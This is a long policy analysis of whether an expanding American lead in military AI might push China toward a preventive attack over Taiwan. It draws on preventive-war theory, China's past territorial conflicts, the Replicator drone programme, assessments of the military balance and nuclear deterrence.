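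Reiter and Lindley both report shares of wars, but the argument about China depends on how often states that expected to fall behind went to war. Calculating that rate also requires counting the expected shifts that passed peacefully, and nobody has a full list of those. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to address this problem statistically in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They estimated the shift in power that pairs of states could have expected and found that war was more likely where the expected shift was larger. That supports the theory, although war is so rare for almost any pair of states in a given year that even a large relative increase leaves it unlikely.

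In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow studied cases in which states had a temporary military advantage, rather than cases in which they went to war. He found that states often do not attack during these windows, because a temporary advantage does not give leaders a political reason to fight. He studied too few cases to estimate how often states do attack. In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argues that windows do cause wars, but that leaders often see windows that do not exist. If he is right, a modest American lead that Beijing overestimated could be as dangerous as a large one.

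The evidence is also biased in both directions. Historians know far more about July 1914 than about the months when a general staff worried about a rival's growth and nothing happened, which makes the motive to attack first look stronger than it is. But a government that expects its growing strength to provoke an attack may build more slowly or offer a concession. The most provocative shifts in power may therefore never appear in the data, which would make the motive look weaker than it is.

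It is hard to say why something did not happen. *China's Escalation over the Senkaku Islands* (Fravel, 2016) points out that non-events are likely to be "overdetermined", meaning that several explanations would each account for them. One example is the American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear program. Doubts about the intelligence, Soviet reluctance and the small size of the expected arsenal all weighed against an attack, and the records cannot show which of them was enough.

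Leaders' talk of a closing window is weak evidence that the window caused a war, because such talk also turns up in years of peace. Moltke called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912, but peace lasted another year and a half. American officers made the same argument in 1950. Leaders also prefer to say that they fought from fear rather than greed. The Carnegie Council article notes that most states that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively.

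A decision that changed when the forecast changed would be better evidence. The Japanese navy's case comes close, because its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, pressed for an early decision once the oil embargo had begun to reduce the navy's fuel reserves.

### China's territorial disputes

China's record bears more directly on Taiwan than Germany's or Japan's. In *Windows and War*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen links Beijing's use of force to how it reads trends. *What Will Drive China to War?* summarises his argument as being that the Communist Party fights when it sees a window of vulnerability opening around its territory or a window of opportunity closing.

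Christensen (2001) observes in *Posing Problems without Catching Up* that weaker powers have attacked stronger ones despite knowing they were weaker overall. He thought Beijing might use force in desperation if Taiwan appeared to be moving towards independence, even if no one in Beijing believed China could occupy the island.

Fravel tested a related idea on all 23 of China's territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. He found that China had used force in six of them and offered concessions in seventeen. Six disputes remained unresolved when he wrote, including the one over Taiwan. He counted sixteen uses of force, which he defined as battles, occupations, raids or blockades involving at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. This definition excluded small clashes between border guards unless China seized land.

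Fravel's explanation is based on bargaining power, meaning how much of the disputed land a state holds and how well it can project military power over all of it. A state whose bargaining power is falling becomes pessimistic about getting what it wants by negotiation, and so has more reason to fight. Fravel finds that China usually used force when its position in a dispute was getting worse, and generally did not when its position was stable or improving. It rarely exploited its superiority over weak neighbours, and it made large concessions to several of them.

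By Fravel's account, about ten of the sixteen episodes followed a decline in China's position. Three assaults on hilltops along the Vietnamese border in the 1980s did not, and he considers the evidence on a reef that China occupied in 1994 too limited to judge. The remaining two are a Chinese advance into land disputed with India and a continuation of the civil war in the islands off the Chinese coast. Fravel also had to judge whether Beijing saw itself as declining, and signs of decline are easier to find when one knows that an attack followed. He partly guards against this by also examining periods when China did not use force.

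Fravel and Fearon seem to disagree about weak states because they describe different kinds of force. Fravel expects a state that already has a weak position to be more likely to use force after a given decline, while in Fearon's formal model a state that starts with poor odds is less likely to attack. Fearon's attacker is trying to win everything in dispute, but much of the force in Fravel's data was meant to show resolve, which does not require winning a war. Since 1949 China has seized less than 3 per cent of the land that it disputed. Its record is therefore stronger evidence that decline makes Beijing willing to shell, ambush or blockade than to risk everything on an invasion.

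Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* also counts against the idea that trouble at home makes China attack. He found that China's leaders were more willing to compromise with neighbours when they faced revolts or a crisis of legitimacy, for example after the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

### Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam

China's attack on India in 1962 fits the argument best. Both countries claimed areas of the Himalayas that neither had fully occupied. China took control of several thousand square kilometres from 1959, and in November 1961 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, ordered his army to set up posts in the disputed areas. By the following summer, Indian troops had built seventy, some behind Chinese positions. Mao Zedong was also dealing with unrest in Xinjiang, the aftermath of a famine, and preparations on Taiwan for an attack on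 the mainland. He concluded that India would keep advancing unless he hit back. Chinese forces attacked in October, won easily, and withdrew from the areas they had taken in the offensive. A Chinese diplomat recalled that Mao had hoped to buy ten years of stability on the border.

The 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union most resembles the scenario that critics of an American AI lead describe, because China attacked a stronger, nuclear-armed rival whose advantage was growing. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and begun to patrol more aggressively, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia. In March 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. But the attack involved only a few hundred men, and it did not stop the build-up. Moscow responded by hinting at a nuclear strike, and Beijing agreed to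 talks that autumn. Fravel thinks China's position later recovered because it moved troops north and Soviet patrols became less assertive.

In Korea in 1950, the danger was more immediate. American-led forces entered North Korea in October and advanced towards the Chinese border, close to some of China's most important industry. China sent in a large army. Its window of vulnerability was opening within weeks, as an enemy army approached, which is why Reiter could classify the intervention as preemptive. China's leaders showed that they would fight a far stronger nuclear power, but they were not acting on a forecast about the balance of power five or ten years away.

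China's 1979 attack on Vietnam is the weakest example of a state striking before a rival grew stronger, because Vietnam was much weaker than China and was not going to overtake it. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and then invaded Cambodia, one of China's few close partners. Soviet encirclement did worry Beijing, and the magazine Foreign Policy includes the attack in a series of wars that China fought when it felt vulnerable or feared decline. Fravel leaves this war out of his data because its main purpose was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion rather than to win land.

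Vijay Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, explains these conflicts differently in his 2026 history of China's wars. According to The Free Press Journal's *What Vijay Gokhale's China's Wars Reveals About Beijing's Strategy*, he sees the war of 1962 as an offensive to humiliate India's leaders, the clashes of 1969 mainly as a signal to Washington that China had broken with Moscow, and the invasion of 1979 as part of Deng Xiaoping's move towards the West. Gokhale's account does not refute Fravel's, since a leader can have such aims and also fear decline, but it makes decline look less like the sole cause.

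Allen Whiting studied eight Chinese uses of force and found that an exaggerated perception of threat was common to them, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *China's Rap Sheet*. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* reports that in 1950, 1962, 1969 and 1979, Beijing issued warnings to deter its opponent before using force. If China did so again, the United States would have some notice that it was approaching a decision. But an invasion of Taiwan would gain more from surprise than any of those operations did, so China might not give a warning.

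China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Foreign Policy* attributes this to the end of one-man rule after Mao, receding threats on China's land borders, a booming economy, and a navy too weak to seize disputed islands. It is hard to separate the effects of these factors. A preventive-war theorist would credit China's improving outlook, while a deterrence theorist would credit its weak navy and the certainty of an American response.

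China continued to use coercion. Zhang (2019) found that it used mostly non-military pressure in the South China Sea after 2007, even though its forces had become much stronger. Fravel describes a similar pattern in the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. China escalated in 2010 and 2012, after Japanese actions challenged its weak claim, but did not launch an armed attack. The Wire's *How China Chooses War*, a review of Gokhale's book, argues that Beijing has changed its methods but is as willing as ever to use force.

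### The Taiwan Strait

All three major crises that China started over Taiwan followed closer ties between the island and the United States. In 1954 the United States was sending fighter aircraft to the Nationalist government there and discussing a defence treaty with it. Mao told his colleagues that they had to find a way to prevent the treaty, and in September China began shelling Jinmen, an island the Nationalists held just off the mainland coast. Taiwan and the United States signed the treaty three months later. By 1958 the United States had more troops and aircraft on Taiwan and planned to base nuclear-armed missiles there. China shelled Jinmen again in August. Mao chose that month partly because a crisis would rally the country behind the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for rapid industrialisation.

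The shellings are the nearest precedent for a Chinese response to growing American military power around Taiwan. They did not reverse that growth. Mao did not try to take Taiwan itself, but China could not land an army there, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a Chinese leader with a modern navy would do.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 had political causes. Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and support for independence there rose from 8 per cent in 1989 to 27 per cent in 1994. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992. When President Bill Clinton let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States in 1995, Beijing saw the decision as American encouragement for Taiwan to separate permanently. China held large exercises and tested missiles near the island, and in March 1996 the tests effectively blockaded its two main ports. There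 was no combat, and Fravel describes the episode as a borderline case.

This case fits his theory and Christensen's, since China acted when its goal seemed to be slipping away. It fits the argument about military AI less well, because the F-16s were one grievance among several and the loss Beijing feared most was political.

Two later crises ended without force. In 1999 Lee described ties across the strait as "special state-to-state" relations, and in 2002 his successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of one country on each side. Beijing issued harsh threats both times. American officials publicly repeated that they did not support independence for Taiwan, and Clinton telephoned President Jiang Zemin in 1999 to say that US policy had not changed. Fravel credits these statements with helping to prevent an attack. China's armed forces were still weak in those years, so Beijing may have had no better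 option than to accept the American assurances.

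## Whether the US lead is growing, and what Beijing believes

In the crises over Taiwan, China reacted to things it could observe, such as aircraft deliveries, a treaty and a president's visit. An American lead in military AI is much harder to observe, and analysts disagree about whether it is growing, partly because they measure different things. The United States can be ahead in AI models, in the computing power that trains and runs them, or in the AI that its armed forces have in service, and the preventive argument depends on the last of these.

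### Models and computing power

The Council on Foreign Relations reported in September 2026 that most observers put the American lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models, at months rather than years, though its size is hard to assess. Chinese developers had appeared to narrow the gap since May. In July the startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which alarmed officials in Washington and investors on Wall Street. Chinese companies also face accusations of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A company that relied on distillation could stay close behind the American leaders but would find it hard to overtake them.

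Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and AI researcher, explains in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute why American companies struggle to turn a discovery into a lasting lead. They publish many of their methods, and developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Dotterrer puts these models only about three months behind the best models. He writes that physicists have understood fission for almost a century, yet only nine states have built a bomb, because governments can control the supply of enriched uranium. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products, and export controls have not fully contained them.

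A lead of a few months matters less to an armed force than to a software company. If a navy needs two years to turn a new model into a working targeting system, its rival will have an equally good model long before that system enters service. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same, because a three-month delay leaves a rival further behind when models are improving quickly. A hacker can use a new model almost at once to look for flaws in an enemy's software, so a short lead probably matters most in cyber operations.

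The American advantage in computing power is larger. By Dotterrer's figures, the United States has more than 4,000 data centres to China's 400 or so, and its biggest AI companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Washington has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though the White House loosened those restrictions in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest clusters of AI chips mainly used hardware of that generation. China can also generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast.

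Some chips reach China illegally. Trevithick describes a scandal involving Nvidia in December 2026 over the diversion of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, said that month that the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips are the kind one would use to put AI into a weapons network.

Even so, only part of an advantage in computing power helps on the battlefield. Big data centres help train models and sort through satellite images at headquarters. But a ship or drone must run its software on the chips it carries when the enemy has jammed its communications.

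### AI in service

Evidence about fielded systems is scarcer, because both militaries keep their weapons' performance secret. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Sam Bresnick and other researchers at Georgetown University, draws on thousands of purchase requests for equipment and software that the Chinese military published over three years. The military wanted drone swarms that coordinate their own attacks, algorithms for targeting satellites, and systems that advise commanders. Several requests closely resembled American programmes, and many set short deadlines, which lets the military try a lot of ideas cheaply.

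The Georgetown researchers expect this approach to keep the gap between the two armed forces narrow, although they think the United States still has important advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. A procurement request doesn't show that a military has the capability it is asking for. China lacks some of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electronic signatures of radars and weapons, and has little recent combat experience to collect it from.

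Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, gave a more alarming account in December 2026. He was discussing the networks that connect China's sensors to its missiles, which could help China hit moving American ships far out in the Pacific. Washington knew that China was adding AI to these networks, Rounds said, but over the past year it had happened "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds sees classified intelligence, so his surprise is worth taking seriously. But he was comparing China's progress with earlier American expectations, not with American forces, so China could still be behind.

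Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, found Chinese weaknesses in the area that worried Rounds. They think China could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance, such as a moving American carrier group. For the study, they interviewed military personnel and officials from six countries, including people who had encountered Chinese forces at sea and in the air. A Chinese unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, and in combat the two might disagree or wait for each other. Recent purges have also removed many senior officers, including members of the commission that runs the armed forces.

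These accounts are compatible, because a network can deliver a ship's position in seconds to officers who are not used to acting on it without orders. *Peace Disease* deliberately looked for weaknesses, because its authors thought that most studies of the Chinese military dwell on its strengths. They still found that China had become more capable in almost every area. Most likely, the United States has an edge in using military AI, but that edge is shrinking.

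Broader comparisons reach similar conclusions. Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (July 2026) collects assessments of the military balance by John Culver, Bruce Jones and Michael O'Hanlon. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, also titled *Who Holds the Advantage?*, all three agree that the United States remains stronger in some areas, that China has closed the gap in others, and that geography, alliances and logistics matter as much as counts of weapons. In April, Culver and his Brookings colleagues Czin and Hass had argued in *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (2026) that the Chinese military had become a technologically advanced and highly lethal force this century.

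Australia's Lowy Institute scores the power of Asian countries each year out of 100. Ng (2026) reports in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* that the American lead over China fell from 6.7 points in 2025 to 5.3 in 2026, the smallest lead since the index began in 2018. Lowy's researchers attributed the change more to American missteps than to Chinese progress, especially the war with Iran, which had worn down US forces and hurt American influence.

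That explanation leaves some room for a preventive motive. China can expect to do better by waiting if it is catching up because it is getting stronger. But if it is catching up because the United States is distracted, a future president could reverse the trend, and Chinese leaders might want to act before that happened. Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultant quoted by Ng, doubts that the American decline is irreversible. Even so, Chinese leaders would be exploiting a temporary American weakness rather than responding to a growing American lead in AI.

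How much AI matters also depends on whether China could take Taiwan without it. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China cannot conquer the island now or any time soon. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, replies that China may already have a credible path to success, though success would be far from certain if the United States intervened. Blair considers a shortage of landing ships China's main problem, but Shugart notes that China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles and has practised using them. In Fearon's model, a state with poor odds today has little reason to attack before they get worse, so if Blair is right, a growing American AI lead would give China little reason to attack first.

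### Replicator and the wait for delivery

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, announced a programme called Replicator, which was supposed to supply US forces by August 2025 with thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) quotes her as saying that it would help overcome China's advantage in mass: "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The Department of Defense (2024) repeated the goal of "multiple thousands" of systems within 24 months when it added a second group of drones and software to the programme.

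Hicks said in August 2024 that production was on track, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft. When the deadline arrived, US forces had received hundreds of drones. A former director of the programme's first phase said that thousands more were on contract and still being built, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is secret. The Washington Times (2025) reports that supporters still consider the programme a success because it changed how the Pentagon buys new technology.

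Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes several problems with Replicator. Some of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The drones the Pentagon chose had technical faults, did not fit easily into existing command networks, and cost too much to build quickly in large numbers. The programme also failed to obtain software that could direct large swarms of different drones, the part that depended most on AI. Because Replicator had no budget line of its own, officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere.

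In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular defence budget. The rest depended on a separate bill in Congress, and the group would have up to five years to commit it. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command should begin work late in 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). Two months after the proposal, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines for the preparations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

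Between an announcement and delivery, a rival has warning of future weakness, but its chance of winning has not yet fallen. In the earlier example, the stake is worth 10, war costs the declining side 2, and the rising side can concede the whole stake for a year.

| Stage | Chance of winning now | Chance expected next year | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.7 |
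| Announced but not fielded | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Fielded | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

Attacking is the better choice only while the weapons are announced but not fielded. Once they are in service, the declining side has less power and can expect worse terms, but it no longer gains by attacking sooner.

The table assumes that the new weapons all arrive at once, and Replicator's did not. Delivery in small batches slows the decline, which weakens the motive to attack. A long delay also gives China time to build its own drones. After one missed deadline, Chinese planners have reason to doubt the next promise. If they thought the weapons would probably be late or disappointing, they would have less reason to attack before the weapons arrived. The same doubts would make the weapons less useful as a deterrent in the meantime.

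Replicator is also a small test of the preventive argument. A senior US official publicly named China as the reason for the programme and gave a delivery date two years away, and China did not attack. Perhaps Beijing did not believe the date, or did not think a few thousand small drones would decide a war. The far larger request for 2027 is a harder test because it would fund a bigger change, delivered over several years.

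The delay may be shorter for software. Dotterrer describes a Pentagon directive to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. If US forces managed that, they could improve the drones and targeting networks they already own without waiting for new equipment to be built. This is the most plausible way for the American lead to grow quickly. But US forces would first need enough compatible drones and chips, and crews who trust the software. China is trying to shorten the same delay. Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, whom Dotterrer cites, argues that Beijing designed its institutions to move civilian technology into military use with few obstacles.

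Taiwan has its own delays. Chao and Bresnick reviewed nearly fifty articles on AI from the island's military journals and its defence ministry's think tank. The writers complain that the ministry has no common technical standards for AI, so each service could end up building its own systems. Even if US forces fielded new weapons on schedule, Taiwan's forces, which would meet an invasion first, might not be able to share data with them.

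### Whether AI would shift the balance suddenly

The argument for a preventive attack requires a shift in military power that is fast as well as large. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in January 2026, examines how AI might change four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that US forces use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience.

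The RAND team's argument about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. In this model, each side destroys enemy aircraft at a rate that depends on how many aircraft it has and how lethal each one is. A side's fighting strength equals the lethality of one aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the example of 300 excellent autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left.

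A threefold advantage in numbers is therefore enough to cancel a ninefold advantage in quality. The researchers took the figure of nine from the advantage that the German Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, had over the American P-51 in 1945. They doubt that any side could do much better against a sophisticated opponent today. Robotic aircraft need no cockpit or trained pilot, and a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 would cost less than a quarter as much as China's crewed J-20.

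Better American AI may not leave China far behind. China already has the advantage in mass that Replicator was meant to offset, and its factories are building ships and aircraft quickly. If both sides have adequate software, the side that produces more hardware may gain more from AI than the side with the best model.

AI helps both forces that are trying to hide and forces that are trying to find them. A hiding force can use it to run decoys, fake radio traffic and time troop movements to avoid satellites. The researchers think these deceptions could make the battlefield more confusing than it is now. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, and clever deception makes the problem harder. An invasion fleet would still have difficulty hiding in the Taiwan Strait, but decoys might conceal which ships carried the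 troops. Taiwan could use the same methods to protect its missile launchers.

RAND's conclusions about command are better news for the United States. RAND expects mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and leave the method to their subordinates, to work best because local units will still know things that headquarters does not. China's system of pairing commanders with commissars makes mission command difficult. In cyber operations, AI could eventually favour defenders by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, though an attacker who took over a defender's security AI would gain a great deal.

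These changes look gradual. RAND's researchers think that reorganising armed forces will be as hard as developing the technology, and that the advantage may go to whichever side handles the transition best. Earlier American advances in military technology were also gradual. The Pentagon began investing heavily in precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s, but the world did not see what they could do together until the Gulf War of 1991.

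A gradual buildup of weapons can suddenly change which side would win. In the example above, 850 drones would lose to the 300 jets, but 950 would beat them. Real battles are much less predictable than Lanchester's equations, so the turning point would be less sharp. But a general staff that believed in such a model could decide that a particular year was its last chance, much as the Japanese navy did based on its forecast of fleet ratios.

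### What Chinese military writers believe

Chinese leaders will act on their own estimate of the trend, whatever Western analysts think. Official plans describe military modernisation in three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplied modern ships, tanks and aircraft, "informatization" linked them through data networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, Chinese strategists expect this third phase to change war as much as mechanisation did in the Second World War. They think each side in a future war will try to paralyse the other's whole system of command centres, supply hubs and strike forces, and that whichever side adopts AI better will have a major advantage.

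This makes it more likely that Beijing would treat a large American lead as a serious loss of power, but it does not show that Beijing expects one. Someone who thinks AI will decide future wars and that China can win the race has a reason to build faster, not to attack. China's behaviour mostly fits that belief. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed underwater drones and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its regulators were considering whether to stop Chinese companies from having their advanced chips made abroad, including in Taiwan. A government planning to start a war soon because it was losing the AI race would have less reason to give up foreign chip manufacturing for the sake of long-term independence.

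Other evidence suggests that China's leaders are anxious. The Georgetown researchers report that these leaders do not trust their own chain of command, worry that it could not keep up in a fast-moving war, and hope that AI will make up for officers who lack experience. If American AI made war even faster, that worry would grow. The Chinese studies reviewed by *The New York Times* describe American AI as a growing danger to China's nuclear missiles.

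Chinese analysts may also overestimate how much of America's AI belongs to its armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a private laboratory owned by Google's parent company, but the Chinese researchers consistently treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still reasons this way, a new commercial model could look like a military advance years before any US military unit could use it. China could then believe the US military lead was growing even if it was not.

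There is some basis for that view. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. But the government and the laboratories do not always have close relations. By March 2026 the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred a leading AI company from government work. A Chinese analyst who followed that dispute would have reason to distinguish what American companies can build from what American forces can use. Xiao's evidence also comes from researchers' reactions to a famous event several years ago, and opinions may have changed since.

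Nobody outside a very small circle in Beijing knows what Xi Jinping thinks about the AI balance. Military journals show what officers are allowed to publish, and procurement documents show what the armed forces want to buy. Neither shows whether Xi expects the American lead to grow, how soon, or whether he connects it with the timing of a decision on Taiwan. Xi may also lack accurate information about the balance. Jones and colleagues warn that corruption in the Chinese military may extend to falsified training certificates and proficiency reports, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have little reason to report bad news. Overly favorable reports could make Xi too confident about a war now, and so more willing to start one before the odds changed. If he knows the reports are unreliable, he could become more cautious.

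### Is uncertainty the danger?

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the effects of such uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. Governments cannot count a rival's algorithms as they count its missiles, and often cannot tell whether a new system is for attack or defence, so they assume the worst. Each side then builds more, and striking early can start to look safer than facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises.

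Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer if governments can observe enough of it. Published test results and the amount of computing power a rival developer uses would give them a rough idea of its progress, even without access to its code. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave plenty of time for misjudgement. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and fears that this speed will lead companies and governments to neglect safety.

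Mueller argues that deterrence depends more on what leaders believe and expect than on how fast the technology moves or what it can do, and leaders can be wrong even when they are certain. He also points out that Chinese leaders may not want to stop American progress. They might let the United States reach AGI first, copy what works, and expect to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory, whereas Xiao found the opposite view among military researchers.

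Kreps and Mueller would give different advice about an American programme like Replicator. Kreps's reasoning favours disclosing how well the drones work, so that Beijing does not have to guess. On Mueller's view, disclosure helps only if it leaves Chinese leaders less alarmed. Fearon's model supports Mueller here, because doubt about a coming shift in power makes a preventive attack less likely. News that the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands should have reassured Beijing. Proof that a software update had made those drones several times as effective would have removed just as much ambiguity, but it would have given China more reason to act soon.

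## What China would have to fear from a lasting US lead

If the US lead in military AI grows and China waits, China could lose the chance to take Taiwan by force. Washington could also win concessions from China more easily by threatening it. In the worst case, the Communist Party might fear for its survival, because a much stronger United States could try to disarm China or overthrow the Party.

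A US lead in conventional military AI could plausibly end China's chance of taking Taiwan and expose it to pressure in smaller disputes. It could hardly threaten the Party's survival as long as China has a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

### Why a stronger army cannot conquer a nuclear power

James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI, from current systems to superintelligence, is unlikely to let one country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army.

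A nuclear power that loses its army can still destroy the invader's cities, whereas a country that lost its army in earlier wars could do little more to hurt the invader. The invader cannot reliably shoot down every missile, nor can it count on destroying all the defender's weapons beforehand if they are well hidden. Swarms of AI-guided drones would win more battles, but marching on the capital would still risk nuclear retaliation.

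Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States. Before 1945 such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive the hostility of a great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the Kim family has kept building them despite America's enormous superiority. The example is imperfect because, as Fearon notes, the North could also devastate Seoul, which is close to the border, with conventional missiles, but China has a far larger nuclear arsenal than North Korea.

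Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

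This also limits coercion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most. Coercion is more likely to work on lesser issues. If US forces could track and disable every Chinese ship near a disputed reef, China might back down rather than risk a nuclear war.

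*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a more extreme version of this, in which a state has, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure while leaving its nuclear deterrent intact. By Fearon's reasoning, even a state with such a weapon could not safely demand anything its rival considered vital.

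### Why Taiwan is within reach of a conventional lead

Fearon allows for two exceptions. AI could help a state take or defend territory if its opponent has no nuclear weapons, or if the opponent has them but does not consider the territory vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for instance, helped it conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh.

The other exception is the one-sided cyber advantage described earlier. It would require American AI to find every Chinese intrusion into US networks and disable the systems Chinese commanders use to see and communicate. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the United States could do it without China finding out beforehand.

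Both exceptions matter for Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and China does not control it, so US forces could stop an invasion by sinking ships, without trying to conquer any of mainland China. A cyber advantage that lasted only a few days might be enough to stop a landing, because a landing depends on many units keeping to a schedule.

But Taiwan is important to Beijing. Fearon names it, with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir, as an issue over which nuclear powers might care enough to risk nuclear war. If China were losing the battle at sea, it could still raise the risk of nuclear war and hope that Washington cared less about Taiwan. A US lead in AI would make an invasion harder, but it would not determine which side was more willing to run that risk.

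China's threat to invade is one reason Taiwan's governments have not declared formal independence. If American forces made that threat no longer credible, Beijing might expect Taiwan to separate permanently, as it feared in 1995.

Invading Taiwan might become harder for China even without a US lead. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. If so, Washington could not remove China's motive to act early by giving up its lead. Conversely, if China got AI-enhanced targeting first, it could use it to disable US forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack.

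### Whether AI could find China's launchers and submarines

Fearon's argument depends on China's ability to retaliate. But according to Foreign Policy's *Is the U.S. Ready for War with China?* (2025), Beijing may not yet believe that its nuclear forces could survive an American first strike and hit back. The United States had an estimated 3,700 operational warheads in 2024, about six times as many as China.

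Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In a war over Taiwan, American strikes on their launchers and command centres could look to Beijing like an attack on its nuclear deterrent. But this danger arises only once a war has begun, so it gives China a reason to avoid war.

China keeps some of its missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals for these trucks much faster than human analysts can. Winter-Levy said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that engineers could train the AI on public photographs of the trucks, since China parades them through Beijing.

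The US would need to strike quickly after sighting a mobile missile launcher, because the launcher can move. A launcher that drives away at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay before the strike to six minutes, the area would shrink to about 80 square kilometres. China could partly offset this by making its launchers faster, since doubling their speed would quadruple the area.

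Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes the threat seriously but stresses how much an attacker would have to do. US forces would need to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the positions to the weapons, and hit the launchers before they moved, while China tried to hide them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, lists some cheap ways to do that, such as hanging nets over roads and building decoys. In a crisis, China could also attack the satellites tracking the launchers, though that would be provocative.

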